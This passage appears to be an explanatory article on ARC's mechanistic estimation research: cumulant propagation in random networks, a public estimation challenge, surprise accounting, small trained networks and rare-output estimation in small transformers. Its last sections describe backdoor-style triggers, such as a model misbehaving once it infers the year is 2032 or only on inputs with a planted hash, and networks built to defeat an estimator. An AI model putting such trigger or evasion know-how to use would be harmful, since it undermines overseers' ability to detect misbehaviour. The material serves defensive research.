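𝔼[XY] = 𝔼[X] · 𝔼[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

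Dropping the covariance gives the presumption of independence, and higher-order cumulants correct products of three or more quantities in a similar way. The estimate proceeds like this:

1. Start with the inputs, whose averages are 0 and variances 1. All other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by the weights. The cumulants of the weighted sums follow exactly from those of the terms.
3. Apply ReLU. Approximate the new cumulants with a series, and keep only those up to some order K.
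4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then report the averages of the outputs.

In a network 256 neurons wide, the input to each first-layer neuron follows a bell curve with a variance of about 2. ReLU turns it into an output with an average of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. These outputs don't follow a bell curve, since none of them is negative. But each neuron in the next layer adds up 256 of them with random weights, and the sum is close to a bell curve, more so in wider networks.

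The first term of the series in step 3 approximates the covariance between two different neurons well, but not the variance of a single neuron. The inputs to two different first-layer neurons typically have a covariance of around 1/8 in size. If it is +1/8, the first term gives an output covariance of 0.0313, close to the true value of 0.0319. A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, which is 2 for the inputs. The first term then gives an output variance of 0.5, but the true value is 0.68. Later terms contain higher powers of the input covariance, which shrink quickly when it is 1/8 but not when it is 2. ARC therefore separately handles the cases where the same neuron appears more than once. Without this and one related adjustment, the error stops falling as networks get wider.

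With both adjustments, the squared error falls like 1/nᴷ. The paper proves this for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. It also proves that, for small enough target errors, the best version of the method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling.

ReLU isn't a polynomial, so ARC tested it by experiment, with widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. It used five random seeds for each setting and treated averages over about 17 billion samples as the true values. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling at K = 4. Using samples spread more evenly than random ones improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about 10.

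ARC conjectures that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and the constant depends on K. At K = 4, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by 16, which is consistent with the poor result at eight layers. The comparisons with sampling are based on the number of arithmetic operations. ARC's method is often slower than sampling in running time, though ARC has not seriously optimised the code.

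Cumulant propagation has a larger advantage for rare events. ARC replaced the last ReLU in networks with four hidden layers with a test of whether the neuron's input exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. The same amount of computation would have allowed 5,695 samples, too few to estimate probabilities far below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that, or about one in 570,000. It beat every baseline until the probabilities were nearly ten thousand times lower. It can do this because it estimates the whole shape of a distribution and calculates the tail from that.

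The estimates can also guide training. ARC trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce the estimated difference between the two networks. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimator's guarantees cover only random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns.

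### Errors over 32 layers

In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these algorithms (ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and set a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network, enough to run it on roughly 65,000 inputs. AIcrowd expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely but allowed any method.

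The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One team reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that it spent most of its effort on an analytic estimator, which it wrongly thought was beating sampling after misreading a table. Its final entry was an improved form of sampling that scored 2.2 times better than plain sampling at equal compute.

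*A technique census of Phase 1*, which a contestant compiled from the published write-ups with help from a language model, measures where the methods fell short. An estimator that tracks only averages and covariances has a squared error of about 9 × 10⁻⁷ however much computation it uses, while the most accurate published entry reached about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Adding third-order cumulants gave a 46-fold improvement at four layers but only a 1.3-fold one at 32. As the depth doubled from 4 layers to 8, 16 and 32, the error grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8, or about 290 in total. ARC's conjectured limit for K = 3 grows eightfold with each doubling, or 512-fold in total. Computations with fourth-order cumulants ran out of memory at 16 layers.

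The contestants also measured how errors at different layers combine. An error in the estimated averages passes from one layer to the next at almost full size, so errors from all 32 layers reach the output. Errors at different layers tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel. This makes the estimate hard to repair one layer at a time, because a correction at one layer can remove an error that was cancelling another. Contestants found that such corrections made the final result worse. Random disturbances faded on the way to the output, while consistent corrections grew, by a measured ratio of about 16 to 1.

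Much of the remaining error was a bias that all the networks shared. Multiplying the final estimates by 0.9921 cut the squared error to about a third, and the same factor worked on networks that weren't used to choose it. This correction was as accurate as tracking all third-order cumulants, with 1/500 of the computation. So modeling each layer more accurately doesn't necessarily make the estimate for the whole network more accurate, and good results at four layers are weak evidence of good results at 32.

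Several teams used the analytic estimates to improve sampling instead of replacing it. For example, an analytic method can estimate the average activations at layer 6, where its errors are still small. If a batch of samples has a higher average than this estimate, the batch is probably unrepresentative, and the team can adjust the final result. This adjustment reduced the squared error by a factor of 2.39.

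The most accurate entries had errors of a few billionths. Their creators had published nothing when the census appeared in August, so the census covers only part of what contestants tried.

For Phase 2, which closed to submissions in October 2026, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep so that cumulant propagation would be more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64. A network 256 wide with four hidden layers has the same ratio, and ARC's own method comfortably beats sampling there. If ARC's conjecture about L/n is right, Phase 1 was a hard test of the method mainly because the networks were too narrow for their depth.

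### Many conditions on one input

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* develops estimates of the probability that k random conditions all hold for the same input.

One example is a random logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". A random assignment of TRUE and FALSE satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so multiplying gives an estimate of (7/8)ᵏ for the probability that all k clauses hold. But clauses that share variables may not be independent. "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or x₄ or x₅" can't both fail, because the first fails only if x₁ is FALSE and the second only if it is TRUE. Both therefore hold with probability 1 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 75%, while multiplying gives 76.6%. With hundreds of clauses, there are many such corrections, and tracking all of them exactly takes exponentially long.

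ARC's method adds one condition at a time. After each step it has a function describing which inputs satisfy the conditions so far, and it simplifies this function before it becomes too complicated. The effect of this simplification on the final answer is unknown at that point, but the remaining conditions come from a known distribution, so the method can use standard linear algebra to find which features of the function are likely to matter later. It keeps those features and drops the rest, and the largest one it drops determines the worst error.

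The method matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, both for random formulas of this kind and for the probability that a random point lies on the right side of k random planes. It does worse for permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. Permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s are easy, because any two of their terms are uncorrelated.

ARC had made the stronger conjecture that, for every problem like this, a mechanistic estimator could keep the sum of its squared errors over every budget finite. Sampling with N samples has a squared error proportional to 1/N, so its sum is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. A finite sum would make the estimator better than sampling by a logarithmic factor. Hilton and colleagues found estimators that achieve this for several problems, including random formulas. The internal OpenAI model then found its counterexample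 to the conjecture, which ARC has verified in the proof checker Lean.

The stronger conjecture mattered because it doesn't contain the undefined word "mechanistic". ARC could have asked AI systems to search for estimators with a finite total, hoping that these would be mechanistic. Some evenly spread sampling methods also have a finite total, so the test was already imperfect. ARC spent about a person-year on the conjecture and now considers that a strategic mistake, partly because it expected that AI systems would soon be able to settle such formal problems.

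### What training adds

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network has random weights before training. ARC expects the inductive step, updating the explanation during training, to be much harder. Its current method tracks the lowest-order departures from a bell curve, but in a trained network particular higher-order ones can matter much more.

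In an extreme case, twenty neurons each output 1 or −1 and their product is always 1, although any nineteen of them behave like independent coin tosses. An estimator that tracks cumulants only up to order 19 misses this dependence. If a later neuron fires whenever the product is 1, the estimator predicts that it fires half of the time, when it always does. A layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10²⁹ groups of twenty, far too many to check, but an explanation would only have to specify the right one.

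Such a group almost never arises by chance, so it has little effect on an average over random networks. But someone who knows that an estimator stops at order K can build a network around a group of K + 1 neurons. ARC's theorem and experiments on random weights give no bound for a network that a person or a training process has selected to defeat the method.

### Counting the surprise

ARC uses *surprise accounting* to tell whether an explanation of a trained network is complete. The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly guessing ten coin tosses has a surprise of ten bits. An explanation's score is the number of bits in the explanation itself, counting each thing that could have been otherwise, plus the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour given the explanation. A lower score is better.

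ARC's example is the undamaged pump circuit, which outputs TRUE on all 256 inputs:

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND is opposite an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, we treat each output as a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, which makes 256 TRUEs in a row much less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78%. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits and reduces the surprise by just over 15, so on its own it gives almost no net reduction. But once we know the pattern, seven more bits about the AND and OR gates remove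 all the remaining surprise. The value of a partial explanation can therefore depend heavily on the others we combine it with.

We can stop looking for a better explanation when the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into producing the behaviour. Under this standard, a table of memorised facts also counts as an explanation if the network did memorise them and no explanation has a lower total.

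### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. Explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy mechanistically. ARC scores the estimate by its total surprise, or by whether it is as accurate as sampling with the same amount of compute.

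The smallest network in the family reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. It has ten parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which works like this for the list 3, 5:

1. After reading 3, its two neurons hold 3 and 0.
2. On reading 5, one neuron computes 5 − 3 = 2. The other computes 3 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0.
3. The score for the first position is the difference between the neurons, 2 − 0 = 2, and the score for the second is −2. The network picks the first position, where the 3 is.

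The trained network does almost the same, but its weights are slightly unequal. Its scores follow six simple formulas, each for a different range of inputs. Four always give the right answer. The other two compare the numbers using weights that differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the numbers are nearly equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. Estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The total surprise is about 40 bits, 22 of them from the two near-equalities between weights. ARC considers this a full understanding, because training plausibly had to do about that much selection.

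Checking each formula separately doesn't scale, because the number of formulas grows exponentially with the length of the list. The next network ARC studied takes three numbers as input, has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimate roughly matches the one from sampling, and ARC thinks, with less confidence, that it more or less understands this network.

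The third network reads ten numbers, has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found that five of the neurons form a fairly separate group. One holds roughly the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent. Others compute the maximum with a different number left out. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

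ARC could not turn its descriptions of five neurons into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in the network it had built. These descriptions are also approximations, and ARC has not tracked how their errors combine. By contrast, running the network on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would regard a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling here as a major research breakthrough.

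For this network, we have plausible explanations of several parts but no reliable way to combine them into a statement about the whole. ARC found these explanations by hand, but expects any solution would have to come mostly from an algorithm.

### Bounds that assume the worst

One way to combine partial explanations safely is to prove a bound on everything they leave out. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others did this for a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, that picks the largest of k numbers. ARC supported the work and describes its results. The researchers wrote several proofs, each giving a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The longest proof checks every input and gives the exact accuracy. Shorter proofs use facts about how the network works, and the shorter the proof, the weaker its bound.

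The bounds weaken because a proof has to account for every interaction between parts of the network, including those irrelevant to its task. Suppose that the right answer scores 1 point higher than the next-best answer, and that an explanation leaves out 10,000 small interactions, each of which could change this margin by up to 0.001 points. In the worst case, they change it by 10 points, so the proof can't show that the right answer scores highest. If the interactions are independent and equally likely to raise or lower the margin, they typically change it by at most 0.1 points and almost never affect which answer scores highest.

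Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic estimate for the same network while visiting ARC. It roughly follows one of the proofs but approximates the leftover interactions instead of bounding them. The estimate is much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

ARC points out that researchers already reason this way about larger networks. In an image-recognition network, for example, they might explain a neuron that detects curves by its connections to an earlier curve detector. They assume without proof that no other neuron cancels the earlier detector's signal, until somebody finds one that does. ARC concluded that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal.

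The heuristic estimate is more accurate only if the leftover interactions behave independently, as they seem to in this network. If training had aligned thousands of small interactions on certain inputs, the estimate could be far too high, though the proven bound would still hold.

### Rare outputs of small language models

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers and about a million parameters in all. The inputs were sequences of independently drawn tokens (words or pieces of words). The rare event was the model choosing a particular token, such as "tree", as its top prediction for the next token. Hilton and Wu chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They allowed each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and measured the true probabilities with about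 a billion runs.

The best method that used the model's internals relied on a presumption of independence. It runs the model on random inputs and splits the final layer's activations for each input into two parts, A and B, which are uncorrelated across the samples. It then combines every A with every B and treats each combination as if it came from a new input. A hundred thousand samples give ten billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The estimate is good if A and B are nearly independent, but it can be badly wrong if the rare event happens only when A and B have a common cause.

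*Importance sampling* changes the distribution of inputs to make the event more likely, then corrects for the change. For example, if "tree" is the model's top output for 1% of the new inputs, and those inputs are on average a million times rarer under the original distribution, the original probability is 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 100 million. Hilton and Wu tried two versions. Both use gradients, which indicate how changing a token would affect the model's output, to find inputs more likely to produce the event. Both outperformed recombining activations, which in turn beat plain sampling and fitting a bell curve to the activations.

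This evidence covers only one kind of event in small models. The two approaches are also less different than they sound, since calculating gradients requires access to the weights, while the recombination method uses only the last layer and does not track how the earlier layers produced it. ARC's later work on random networks gave a different result, perhaps because cumulant propagation follows every layer and the weights have no learned structure.

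Importance sampling works only if a search can find inputs that trigger the event. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could try changing the dates in news articles, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit. An estimator that reads the weights wouldn't need a convincing article. If it found three neurons that each check one detail, and determined that the model misbehaves when all three fire, it could give the misbehaviour a positive probability without identifying what makes any of them fire.

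Cryptography provides cases where no feasible search would find an input that makes a model misbehave. A *hash function* turns an input into a string that is easy to compute but hard to work backwards from. Suppose a model misbehaves only on inputs whose hash starts with 100 zeros. A random input has about a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being one of these, so it is correct to estimate that the probability of misbehavior on random inputs is almost zero, but this offers no protection against someone who planted the trigger and already has such an input. Hilton suggests that an estimator might accept an indirect description of the inputs, such as "those whose hash starts with 100 zeros", and work out how the model behaves on them without finding one.
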